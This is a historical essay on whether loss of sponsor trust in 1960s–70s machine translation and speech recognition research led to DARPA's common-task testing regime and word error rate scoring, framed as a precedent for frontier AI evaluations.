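# Credibility crises and the origin of evaluation regimes: from 1960s language research to frontier AI

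## What does it mean to say that a credibility crisis produced an evaluation regime?

In the 1960s and 1970s, American research on machine translation (getting a computer to turn text from one language into another) and speech recognition (getting it to write down what a person says) lost the trust of the government agencies that paid for it. Support returned in the mid-1980s, along with regular quantitative tests. Research groups took on the same task, trained their systems on the same material and had their results scored by an agreed formula. Much of AI research now works in a similar way, and explanations of why often start from this episode. The episode also looks like a precedent for current demands that AI companies submit their most capable models to testing. On this reading, researchers promise too much, their sponsors lose patience, and the researchers must accept testing to win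 them back.

The best-known version of this story comes from two researchers who worked in the field. Mark Liberman's *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of an IBM speech researcher, begins the story with John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. Pierce chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding translation research. In 1969 he published a scornful letter about speech recognition, which Liberman thinks did even more damage. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and organised it around tests. The government's standards bureau, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scored the tests as a neutral party.

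Kenneth Church makes the causal claim most bluntly in *Emerging trends* (2017), a tribute to Wayne. He says that Wayne's emphasis on evaluation protected against Pierce's charge of "glamour and deceit", and that no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. Church credits this claim to Liberman, though it is hard to know what sponsors would have refused. Liberman himself is more tentative in the obituary, writing that DARPA's key motive at first "seems mainly to have been" to persuade sceptics. In the abstract of a talk at the 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS 2011), he described the method's beginnings as "an attempt to ensure against fraud".

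Both writers may be right, but people rarely use obituaries and tributes to question how much someone mattered, and both writers were on the winning side (Liberman counts Church among the "heroes" who fought for statistical methods in the 1980s).

### Benchmarks, regimes and two reasons to test

A credibility crisis is a period in which the people who fund or permit a line of work stop believing what its practitioners say about it. Arvind Narayanan (2024) applies the term to this case in *Pre-read*, a note for students on a university course. A funding cut alone is not a credibility crisis, because a sponsor may cut a field it still believes in when its budget shrinks or a war ends.

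A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components: a defined prediction problem, data split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits that the system has to identify. The best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, so researchers regard MNIST as solved. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a community of researchers has to adopt the data and the metric as its shared way of comparing methods.

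An evaluation regime is a standing arrangement of repeated tests, with agreed rules and a recognised scorer, on which money, permission or reputation depends. If a student downloads MNIST and runs a program that does badly on it, no sponsor will hear of it. DARPA, by contrast, sometimes gave the winners of its challenges further grants and research contracts, as David Donoho notes in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023).

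The speech and translation systems of the 1980s each did one job, whereas a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability evaluation tests what such a model can do. A safety evaluation tests whether it could cause or enable serious harm, or whether the safeguards around it work. The same problems can be used for both. If a test measures how well a model breaks into computers, a firm shopping for a security tool would treat it as a capability evaluation and welcome a high score, while an official worried about criminals would treat it as a safety evaluation and find the same score alarming. Pierce's complaint was entirely about capability. He thought that the typical speech recogniser "does very little or flops in an obscure way".

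### The claim in five parts

Put so that someone could check it in any case, old or new, the claim is that:

1. People in the field made large promises.
2. The results disappointed those who had been counting on them.
3. A party with power over resources withdrew them or threatened to.
4. Whoever renewed the support made regular testing a condition of it.
5. The testing restored support.

Promises are the easiest part to find and the easiest to misrepresent. The ones that count were made to a sponsor who then provided money. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an episode from 1966, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose AI research DARPA was funding, assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. The episode shows overconfidence, but it was an assignment to students rather than a promise to a sponsor, and it concerned vision, not language.

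Research can disappoint because its results fall short or because nobody can tell what the results were. Pierce complained of both. He wrote that projects consumed a lot of money and time and yielded no clear knowledge that the next project could build on. Testing doesn't directly improve a bad system, but it does address the complaint that nobody can tell good work from bad. We would therefore expect a crisis over unclear results to end in testing more often than a crisis over plain failure.

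The evidence for a withdrawal of resources is a decision by whoever controls the money. Pierce controlled no agency's budget, but he had the standing to persuade those who did. A cut that follows a harsh report suggests that the report may have influenced it, but agencies cut programmes for many reasons, and critics are common.

The hardest part to establish is that the funding was conditional on the tests. This requires some reason to think the money would not have come without them, beyond the fact that the two came together. A rejected proposal that included no tests would be good evidence, as would testimony from the official who had to defend the budget. The method's later popularity is weak evidence, since Liberman reports that speech and language researchers now use it even when no funder requires it.

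"Restored support" covers two effects. In 1986 Wayne had no scores from his new programme, so the plan to test must have won over the sceptics. Liberman credits the later scores with giving proof of gradual progress, which helped to justify stable funding for several decades while the technology still had no runaway commercial success. The first effect did not guarantee the second, because five years of flat scores would have given DARPA an excellent reason to stop the funding.

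### Cause, permission or mere order

Even if all five parts hold, "produced" can be read in three ways. On the strongest reading, the crisis caused the testing, and nobody would have set up the regime if sponsors had kept believing the researchers. On a more modest reading, the crisis made testing acceptable. Some people already wanted tests for other reasons, and the loss of trust gave them an opportunity to introduce them or left the researchers unable to refuse. On the weakest reading, testing came after the crisis but would have come anyway, as computers got cheaper and data became easier to share.

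The practice existed before it was needed to restore credibility, which helps tell these interpretations apart. Liberman describes comparing algorithms on fixed data with automatic scores as the way Jelinek's group at IBM worked, and says that Wayne "adopted" the idea. He also mentions a motive unrelated to distrust. From the mid-1980s, Jelinek wanted to share the cost of expensive resources such as dictionaries and collections of translated text, and some of DARPA's effort grew out of that.

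There are older cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka, in a footnote, point to Bill Highleyman, who set out many of the same principles in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters and sent his dataset to other researchers. Raji and colleagues describe standard reports from 1962 that compared computers on prototype tasks for buyers, and by 1976 the US government was using test programs when it bought machines. Buyers choosing between several vendors have a reason to test, with or without a scandal. Moritz Hardt argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s and came from little more than common sense and intuition.

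Another way is to look at neighbouring fields that had no such rescue. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Hardt and Benjamin Recht say the pressure in machine learning came from the researchers themselves, who saw in the late 1980s that their discipline needed a more rigorous way to judge progress on concrete tasks. David Aha, then a graduate student, built a repository of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, and people began to reuse those datasets as benchmarks. Raji and colleagues date the repository to 1987, a year after Wayne's programme began.

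So a field can acquire benchmarks without a funder withdrawing, and the strongest reading fails if it is about the idea of testing. The Irvine repository had no referee or schedule, and no grant depended on a score. But a narrower reading can survive, which is that a crisis might explain why a funder made an existing practice compulsory. Church's statement is a claim of that kind. Neither IBM's earlier work nor Highleyman's refutes or supports it.

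### How later writers tell it

Freiesleben and Zezulka open their paper with the sequence in almost its simplest form: grand promises, disappointed expectations, cuts in government funding, and then DARPA's adoption of what they call the Common Task Framework in the late 1980s. They mention neither Pierce nor Wayne in this account. They also describe a different problem for DARPA, whose own staff had to work out whether anyone had made progress, whereas in Liberman's account the agency had to convince outsiders that its new programme was sound. Either problem might lead an agency to adopt testing, but only the one Liberman describes involves winning back a sponsor.

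Raji and colleagues, who warn that their history is "stylized", say that the framework was introduced in response to an assertion by "Wendell Pierce", a mistake for John Pierce. The assertion they quote, about a field deceived by the glamour of theory, comes from Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), where Donoho was paraphrasing Pierce's opinion of translation research. In the passage that Liberman reproduces from the 1969 letter, Pierce was writing about glamour and deceit in speech recognition.

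The accounts also disagree about who did what, and when:

- Liberman has the method start in Jelinek's group at IBM and reach DARPA through Wayne's speech programme in 1986, with translation among the later additions. His 2011 abstract gives 1987 as the starting year for DARPA's speech and language research in general.
- Donoho also starts with IBM, but he has DARPA adopt the method for machine translation, by the late 1980s. He says that translation research revived "only because" it had found a way around Pierce's accusations.
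- *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) keeps translation and gives the year as 1986, which joins Donoho's subject to Liberman's date.
- *More than Marketing?* (2024) divides the credit: DARPA funded the evaluation of speech-to-text systems, while IBM worked on the framework.
- Raji and colleagues have Jelinek naming the Common Task Framework. Donoho gives that name to Liberman, whose obituary of Jelinek speaks of a "common task method".

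Some of this is ordinary imprecision, but the disagreement over speech and translation matters. The two fields had separate crises, with different documents and possibly different sponsors, so evidence that testing rescued one is not evidence about the other.

People also tell the story for different purposes. Liberman presented it in a lecture that Language Log's *Lecture tomorrow at the Simons Foundation* (2015) said was relevant to the reproducibility crisis in biomedical research, where many published findings had failed to hold up. Donoho wanted statisticians to teach the method. Raji and colleagues use the story to criticize researchers who now present benchmarks such as ImageNet (labelled photographs) or GLUE (a set of language exercises) as measures of general ability. In their view, the framework suited narrow, practical tasks, and these researchers are using it to promote the glamour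 and deceit it was meant to prevent.

These accounts are not independent of one another. Donoho says he is following Liberman closely. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite Liberman and Donoho, and Raji and colleagues cite Liberman, Donoho and Church. Most of what circulates about the crisis and the rescue goes back to Liberman and Church, and Church draws on Liberman's talks. The two also wrote *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021) together, where they describe the effect of ALPAC rather mildly, saying that machine translation was a more popular topic before the report than after it, especially among American funding agencies.

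*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) gives an independent account that fits poorly with the others. It draws on interviews with language researchers, and the senior ones remembered an earlier period of "patient money" from DARPA, when the agency asked for no deliverables and a good demonstration was one that astonished people. One of them credited the demand for metrics to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, fifteen years after Wayne's programme began. This is one person's memory, and the tests may have reached other parts of the field long after they reached speech. But if DARPA was still funding language research without metrics well after 1986, the claim that research could not have won funding without them may hold for speech recognition but not for language research as a whole.

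## What happened to translation and speech research between 1966 and the 1980s?

Translation got into trouble first. By 1963 the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had funded machine translation for about a decade, and opinions about its prospects were strong and conflicting. The three agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for an advisory committee. Pierce chaired the committee, known as ALPAC, which first met in April 1964 and published *Language and Machines* in 1966. In *ALPAC* (1996), a retrospective on the report, Hutchins notes that two of the members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it.

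The committee decided that an agency could justify paying for this work if it was good science with some relevance to the agency's mission, or if it showed clear promise of cutting costs soon, improving performance or meeting an operational need. The members judged translation research mainly by the second standard, because the agencies had been paying for practical results. A project that taught linguists a good deal about syntax but produced unreadable English would meet only the first standard.

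### Did anyone need machine translation?

Before looking at any computer output, the committee asked whether the government was short of translation, and found a surplus of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators registered for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service, which supplied translations to government agencies, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

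ALPAC followed up with 45 information offices, most of them in government, that had told a congressional committee that a lack of translators had limited their work. Of the 25 that replied, nine clearly confirmed this. Seven of those nine said they lacked authorised posts, and only one said it could not find qualified people. The whole translation industry employed fewer than 5,000 people, many of them part-time, and ALPAC was puzzled that anyone would spend large sums on mechanising it. It wrote that there was no point in trying to meet "some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation".

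This part of the case has little to do with credibility. If the government already had more translators than it could use, even researchers with modest claims and excellent measurements would have struggled to justify their budgets. The committee admitted that its attitude might have been different had there been a pressing need. Hutchins faults the committee for considering only American scientists' and agencies' demand for translations from Russian, and ignoring other languages and the needs of commerce.

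### What the machines produced

The promises are harder to document. ALPAC describes the field's practical goal as English text that was useful, accurate and eventually indistinguishable from an American scientist's own writing, but where it sets out that goal, it names nobody who promised a sponsor to reach it by a certain date. It also describes a demonstration in January 1954, when Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating simple, selected sentences, such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine". In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project tried to produce usable translations and had to bring in human editors. The edited translations took slightly longer than ordinary human ones and cost more.

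The committee printed recent translations of the same Russian article about space biology from four systems. One system rendered guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". Another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics", and two gave both onion and bow as translations of a single word, leaving the reader to choose. The committee remarked that the 1954 sentences were more readable. Hutchins thinks this comparison was a major flaw. The 1954 program could handle only a restricted set of sentences that its builders had chosen, while the newer systems were general-purpose and were translating text that nobody had prepared for them. The committee did not mention that two of the four were still experimental prototypes.

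A reading test gave better evidence. In 1965 D. B. Orr and V. H. Small of the American Institutes for Research compared how well people read the same Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, the raw output of the Air Force's system, and that output after an editor had corrected it. ALPAC reports how far the readers of each machine version fell short of the readers of the human translation:

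| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

So readers could understand a fair amount of the raw text. The last figure is more awkward for the field, because editing hardly improved comprehension in earth sciences.

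The committee also ran its own experiment because it found that the government had no reliable way to measure translation quality. John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist and committee member, had both human and machine translations evaluated. Hutchins calls Carroll's results the principal basis for the committee's conclusion that raw machine output was mostly decipherable but sometimes wrong, and slow and painful to read. He adds that the study influenced many later evaluations of machine translation. Based on Carroll's findings, the committee assumed in its cost estimates that raw machine output took twice as long to read as a good human translation. When the cost of readers' time was included, human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

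Edited output did not save money. The Air Force's machine-aided translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, against $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 (per 1,000 English words, so the comparison is rough), and experts preferred its translations. It guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days, while the average document spent 109 days in the Air Force system.

Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, didn't dispute the verdict. He told Pierce that machine translation currently served "no useful purpose without postediting". He was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day, but said nobody knew how soon researchers would have the basic knowledge it required.

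The sponsors' own advisers tested the product before trust was lost, and the results helped end the funding. In the usual story, testing is introduced afterward to restore trust.

### The money, and what the agencies did with it

ALPAC said the government had spent roughly $20 million on machine translation and closely related subjects over ten years, and this is the figure people remember from the report. It estimated that the government spent about $13 million a year on translation of every kind. Hutchins checked the appendix behind the $20 million and found that it covered much more than American translation research. It included $59,000 for the committee itself, about $101,000 for a group in Cambridge, England, and nearly $1.4 million for linguistic work at the University of Pennsylvania that few people regarded as translation research even then. Almost $12 million came from the armed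 services with no details of who had received it, and Hutchins suspects that much of this paid for computer equipment. He estimates that $12 million to $13 million went to translation research proper, but he still thinks the committee was right about the poor return.

The recommendations, published by the National Research Council, fill a single page and cover two kinds of spending. The first is computational linguistics, which sponsors should support "as science" without asking whether it would soon help anyone translate. The second is improving translation itself, for which the committee suggested nine topics, starting with practical methods for evaluating translations. These evaluations were meant for the agencies that bought translations, which were paying $9 to $66 per 1,000 words with no good way to tell what they were getting. The committee did not suggest that researchers could win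 back their grants by submitting to tests.

Pierce supported further research on language. Another academy committee feared that the report, read on its own, would end support for computational linguistics as well, and asked him to say what that field needed. He proposed $2.5 million to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centres. By ALPAC's count, machine translation had received less, an average of $2 million a year. ALPAC also favoured using computers to help human translators. It cited a small experiment at a West German military agency, in which translators without a computer-made glossary of the technical terms in their text needed on average 66% more time than those who had one.

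Hutchins says the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, but he warns against exaggerating its effect. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had stopped in 1962, and Harvard's in 1964. Georgetown's project, which the committee criticised by name, had received no funding since 1963. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The funding agencies had begun to reduce their support before Pierce's committee reported, and may have commissioned the report partly because their doubts were growing.

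The damage to the field's reputation is clearer. Hutchins writes that for years an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about". As late as 1984, a conference of computational linguists held a panel on whether another ALPAC could happen. This is good evidence of a full credibility crisis, because the distrust spread well beyond the three agencies and outlasted their decision.

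### Pierce turns to speech

Speech recognition had a failed forecast of its own. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, one of the best-known advocates of interactive computing, estimated that significant speech recognition would arrive by 1965, according to a column in Communications of the ACM. (A few years later, when Licklider was at IBM, he told ALPAC that he would not advise the company to set up a machine translation service.)

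Pierce's letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", appeared in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in October 1969. A set of slides, IEEE's *Speech Rec* (2021), reproduces its blunt abstract: "Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous." Pierce then made two separate arguments.

One was that people hear much less than they think they do and fill in the rest from what they know. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a Japanese commentary that shares the letter's title, retells Pierce's example of a conversation on a noisy train, which a native speaker of English can follow but a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine would need something close to a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language to recognise speech in general.

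Pierce's other criticism was about how people in the field worked. He wrote that most of them behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". In Furui's summary, Pierce complained that they were having experiences rather than doing experiments. A failed experiment still teaches something, because the experimenter knows which idea was being tested. Someone who builds an entire recogniser that performs badly may not know which part caused the failure. Tests could help with that problem, but they couldn't give a machine a native speaker's knowledge.

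Furui says that this judgement led Bell Laboratories to stop its research on speech recognition. Fumitada Itakura, on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it a few years later. This was a real withdrawal of resources, but by a company from its own research. If the letter had also deterred the government, funding for speech research should have been scarce over the next few years.

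### ARPA sets targets in advance

In 1971, two years after Pierce's letter, ARPA (as DARPA was then known) began a five-year, $15 million programme called Speech Understanding Research. In *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions* (1977), Lea describes it as the first large-scale effort to build systems that could understand spoken sentences. Lea adds that the letter had left the field in a "defensive posture", which made the programme's goals look very ambitious.

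A study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie-Mellon University drew up the goals. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history, quotes their report at length. The initial specification had called for a system that could handle 10,000 words over the telephone by 1973. The group answered that three years was not enough, and that five years gave a reasonable chance of success at an easier task. Wolf, in *Voice Technology and BBN*, quotes the target they settled on. By 1976 there should be a system that could:

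- accept continuous speech from many cooperative speakers of General American English, in a quiet room, through a good microphone and with only slight tuning for each speaker;
- handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a "highly artificial syntax" and a well-defined task;
- make less than 10% semantic error;
- run in a few times real time on a computer that performed 100 million instructions per second.

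The group gave this "a moderate chance of success". With an artificial syntax, the designers decided beforehand which sentences a user was allowed to say. Semantic error measured whether the system had interpreted the request correctly, so a system could get a word wrong and still be scored as right. One system got 19% of its test sentences wrong when scored word for word, but only 9% when scored on whether it produced the right database query.

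The group also wanted public data. In a passage that KubeDojo's history reproduces, it warned that people would make claims about all sorts of systems, and that without good, publicly available speech data "it will never be possible to understand the claims or their basis". Pierce had made a similar complaint about how the field worked, but this group wanted the research to go ahead. ARPA had a plan for public data and numerical targets fifteen years before Wayne's programme.

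### Four systems and one pass

Carnegie-Mellon's early speech systems got most sentences wrong on average. The first, Hearsay-I, which the university demonstrated in June 1972, got 69% wrong across a range of tasks, though only 21% on a chess task for which its builders had trained it carefully. Dragon lowered the average to 51% in 1974. Reddy, who headed the university's speech effort, reports these figures in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*.

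Harpy did best in the end, and its design shows how much the artificial syntax helped. Before anyone spoke to it, a program spent 13 hours combining every permitted sentence, with its possible pronunciations, into one network of about 15,000 nodes. Harpy then worked through the recorded speech from left to right, comparing each short segment of sound with the network and dropping any path that scored much worse than the current best. It typically examined only about 3% of the nodes, but it could not recognise a sentence that was not already in the network.

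*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reproduces Lea's later comparison of the final results. The "choices" column gives the average number of words the grammar allowed next at any point in a sentence. Computing is measured in millions of instructions per second of speech, and the target worked out to about 300.

| System | Task | Test sentences | Speakers | Choices | Semantic error | Computing |
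|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie-Mellon) | Document retrieval | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie-Mellon) | Document retrieval | 22 | 1 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | Travel planning | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| System Development Corporation | Data retrieval | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Reddy was certain that the targets had been met, and called the effort one of the few five-year predictions in AI that had come true on time and within budget. Lea wrote more cautiously that people considered the goals "substantially met" by Harpy, and Erman and colleagues say that Harpy alone clearly met and exceeded them.

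However, all of these writers had worked on the programme, some from the start. Reddy belonged to the group that set the targets, and he then led the laboratory that met them. Dennis Klatt, who published a review of the programme in 1977, was also a member of the group, and HWIM had used his work on speech synthesis.

A sceptic could also question the wording of the target, which called for "many" speakers and "slight" tuning. Harpy was tested on five speakers, each of whom first had to read out 20 to 30 sentences. It used far less computation than the target allowed, but it ran on a slow machine and took about 80 times as long as the speech itself, so a three-second request needed four minutes. In Harpy's favour, the test took place in a computer terminal room, which was noisier than the quiet room in the specification. I think the numbers alone show that Harpy passed on any fair reading,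 since its error rate over 184 sentences could have nearly doubled without breaching the limit.

Hearsay-II's result is much less reliable. Its 9% error rate on 22 sentences amounts to two mistakes, and a third would have put it over the limit. Reddy reports a 16% error rate with the same simple grammar, on about 100 sentences that the developers had also used for training. A system should do better on its training sentences than on new ones, so the difference is probably due more to the small number of test sentences than to the system itself.

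Comparing the laboratories is harder still. The table shows three tasks of very different difficulty, although the online history says the contractors all took on the same one. HWIM's grammar allowed about six times as many words at each point as Harpy's. HWIM's 56% error could mean a worse system or a harder problem, and Erman and colleagues concede that there was no agreed way to tell. Lea thinks the other two groups were trying to handle more of ordinary English and ran out of time to test and refine their systems.

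### The money stops anyway

Work on the Hearsay-II speech system stopped at the end of 1976, when the programme ended. Wolf, whose firm had built HWIM, acknowledged that such systems were not ready for immediate use but said this had never been the goal. In July 1977 ARPA still joined the armed services in paying for a review of the project, and the reviewers asked each laboratory what it would do with one or five more years of work. But no programme of the same kind followed until Wayne's.

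It is unclear why ARPA let the work lapse. The programme ran for its planned five years, so its ending does not prove that anyone had lost faith in it. The agency may have wanted something it could use, or may have doubted that Harpy's method would extend to a richer language. Support ended even though one system had met the sponsor's numerical targets. If testing did protect speech research after 1986, having a target and meeting it cannot alone explain why.

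The two programmes also differed in important ways. The first was a test but not yet an evaluation regime, because it built up to a single deadline, used tasks that varied between laboratories, and had nothing like the neutral scoring that NIST later provided.

Some of the people involved saw the problem at the time. Lea wrote in 1977 that future systems needed to be tested on "a common task", with the same speech data, or else with measures that could show whether 50% on a hard task was better than 95% on an easy one. His reason was that nobody could compare the systems, which was a concern for researchers as much as for sponsors. His laboratory had already studied the feasibility of a common task while the programme was running. When Wayne started his programme in 1986, he gave every group the same task, as one of ARPA's own contractors had recommended nine years earlier.

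Government funding for translation returned later and separately, in the 1990s, and again came with required tests. By then DARPA had been testing speech systems for several years. The translation tests may therefore have been a response to ALPAC, as Donoho's account suggests, or they may have been how the agency now ran its language programmes. The long gap between ALPAC and the tests makes the second explanation more likely, but doesn't rule out the first.

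### Which parts of the claim hold

The best evidence that a sponsor made testing a condition of support comes from 1971, which the popular version of the story leaves out. ARPA's study group set the targets before the contractors started work, while researchers were still stung by Pierce's letter. But ARPA was not restoring support it had withdrawn, since the withdrawal on record was by Bell Laboratories. The restart of 1986 better fits the claim that a sponsor withdrew support and then restored it on condition of testing, but the funding gap before it came after the programme had succeeded by its own standard.

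| Part of the claim | Translation | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Large promises | Partly: an ambitious goal and a famous demonstration | Partly before 1969; clearly in the 1971 targets |
| Disappointing results | Yes, and measured | Yes in Pierce's view in 1969; disputed in 1976 |
| Withdrawal of resources | Yes, though it began before the report | Yes at Bell Laboratories; at ARPA only after 1976, for unclear reasons |
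| Testing as a condition of renewal | Tests accompanied the money in the 1990s; no sign that ALPAC was the reason | Likely in 1986; the 1971 targets were a condition of new support |
| Testing restored support | Not shown | No in 1976; yes after 1986, on Liberman's account |

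## Why did regular testing satisfy the funder, and why did researchers accept it?

Before the tests began, DARPA managers often had little way of telling whether the AI research they funded was any good. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) draws on a history that DARPA commissioned, which describes managers who lacked the technical knowledge to assess the work. The researchers had that knowledge, but they kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing one another in front of their funder. At review meetings, managers judged the work by atmosphere and body language, including how much the speaker was sweating.

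This could expose a bad talk, but managers also had to defend their budgets to people who had not been in the room, and it didn't help with that. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) compares a funding agency to an estate agent, who never owns the house. DARPA stood between researchers with something to sell and a Department of Defense that might or might not want to buy it.

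Koch and Peterson credit the idea to Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, who proposed a speech recognition contest in 1985. The grant would go to whoever transcribed the most words correctly from recordings that no entrant had heard, and every entrant would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987. In their account, Wayne made Sears's idea work, and Sears wanted to quantify DARPA's return immediately. Koch and Peterson interviewed DARPA and NIST staff who had introduced the tests, so their account is more than a retelling of Liberman's, although he also supplied them with a history of the field.

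The grant may not have hung on a single result. Carnegie Mellon's system lost in 1987 and was back the following year.

### The common task method, step by step

Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, describes the arrangement that grew from this, which he calls the common task method. He matches parts of it to Pierce's complaints, and the remaining matches are easy to infer.

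The organisers began by publishing a detailed task definition and evaluation plan, which they had written in consultation with researchers. Pierce had mocked people who set out to solve "the problem" because of a private inspiration. Under a published plan, everyone had to solve the same problem, and nobody could claim afterwards to have been aiming for a different result.

Every group then received the same training data, from which its system learned, and the same development data, on which it could try the system out. Pierce had complained that researchers learned nothing from one project that helped with the next. If two groups train on the same recordings and one does better, clearer speakers can't explain the difference, so its rivals have good reason to study its method. The 1976 comparison had broken down because the laboratories had worked on different tasks, without this common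 basis. Collecting speech is expensive, and the Linguistic Data Consortium was founded in 1992 to supply it. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, say that poor access to shareable data had been holding the field back.

A third set of recordings was withheld from the researchers until the test. This was the main protection against deceit, including self-deceit, which Pierce thought as common among researchers as among their sponsors. A developer who has heard the test sentences can tune a system to them without meaning to cheat. Early tests fell short of this standard. According to the consortium's notes, the March 1987 tests used only four speakers, three men and a woman, with 25 sentences each. The sentences were not chosen truly at random, according to the same notes, although earlier descriptions had called the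 choice random. In April 1988 Carnegie Mellon reported results for another system on 150 sentences from the two 1987 test sets. Reusing sentences weakens a test if developers have had time to study them.

NIST wrote the scoring software and published it at the start. A group could use it to see how badly its system had failed and on which words, so failures were less obscure than the ones Pierce had complained of.

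NIST also did the official scoring, so a sponsor didn't have to take a laboratory's word for its own success. A log from NIST (2000) records corrections to one test, on telephone conversations. The day after first posting the results, NIST noted a bug in an entry from BBN, the firm that had built HWIM in the 1970s. It relabelled the faulty run "bbn1-bug" and listed a further BBN run beside it. AT&T also sent in a corrected run, and NIST recomputed a combined result that had used both firms' output. NIST was lenient in accepting corrections after it had posted results, but readers could see who had made a mistake and what had changed. A laboratory reporting on itself might have preferred to leave those details out.

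The last step was a meeting where every site explained its methods, along with the results, to the sponsor and its competitors. Liberman credits this step with producing the "simple, clear, sure knowledge" that Pierce had found missing. Scores showed only that one system did better than another, so the sites that did worse needed the meeting to learn why.

Regular testing did not answer Pierce's other argument, that machines lacked a native speaker's knowledge of the language. If he was right, DARPA would be paying for tests that accurately showed the systems failing.

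### Word error rate

The score for speech was the word error rate. Someone first writes down what the speaker actually said, which gives a reference transcript. A program then lines up the system's output with the reference so as to keep the number of errors as low as it can, and counts three kinds: substitutions (*S*), where the system wrote the wrong word; deletions (*D*), where it missed a word; and insertions (*I*), where it wrote a word that nobody said. With *N* words in the reference,

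$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose the speaker says "do not send the second ship to the gulf" and the system writes "do send a second ship to the gulf today".

| Reference | do | not | send | the | second | ship | to | the | gulf | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | do | – | send | a | second | ship | to | the | gulf | today |
| **Error** | | deletion | | substitution | | | | | | insertion |

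There are three errors against nine reference words, so the word error rate is 3/9, or about 33%. Although both sentences have nine words, comparing them position by position, without aligning them first, would give eight errors, because the missing "not" shifts almost every word after it. Since *N* counts only the words in the reference, a system that adds enough extra words can have an error rate above 100%.

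The example also shows a flaw in the measure. Dropping "not" reverses the meaning of the order, while writing "a" for "the" hardly matters, yet each counts as one error. Koch and Peterson say that people at the time acknowledged that the score was crude and made no allowance for meaning, idiom or a word's importance in the sentence. The programme of the 1970s had instead counted semantic errors, which is closer to what a user cares about but requires someone to decide what counts as a correct understanding for each task. Word error rate needs only a transcript that people accept as right, which leaves very little to argue about. A test for dangerous behaviour may have nothing comparable to that transcript.

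### What the funder gained

A manager could report the test score to others and compare it with the previous year's. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* displays a graph of the history of its speech tests. Church and Hestness print a chart of thirty years of progress and say that such plots help sell the research to potential sponsors.

*1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a lowest word error rate of 13.5%, down from 16.2% the year before. If the rate kept falling by one sixth a year, it would halve in just under four years. A manager's superior could follow this without knowing anything about acoustics. He might ask whether the second year's recordings were easier. He might also ask about computing time, because the best system that had to finish within ten times the length of the recording had an error rate of 16.1%.

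A falling error curve was also a better argument for renewal than the single target of the 1970s. When Harpy met that target in 1976, the sponsor could consider the job done, and if Harpy had missed it, the sponsor could have considered the job hopeless. A curve that was still falling suggested that another year of funding would bring further improvement. This may partly explain why support lasted after 1986 when it had lapsed after a success ten years earlier, but computers and data had also improved, and there is no way to isolate the effect of the tests.

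Published scores made it harder for researchers to overstate their progress, since a field with a published error rate of 15% can't very well tell its sponsor that the problem is solved. Church and Hestness recall that in the boom years, computational linguists promised agencies more with each proposal and declared the earlier problems solved at the end of each round. When Church was about to publish a program for labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, people told him that this and all the other problems in syntax had been solved. He nervously presented the work in 1988 anyway, and found that his colleagues were pleased to see something that worked and could stand up to evaluation. They had known for some time that the claims were hollow, but nobody had been saying so.

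### What the researchers gained

Researchers had little choice at first, because they needed grants. Koch and Peterson say that scarce money helped persuade them to accept regular testing. Needing money would explain why they took part in DARPA's tests, but not what they did between tests.

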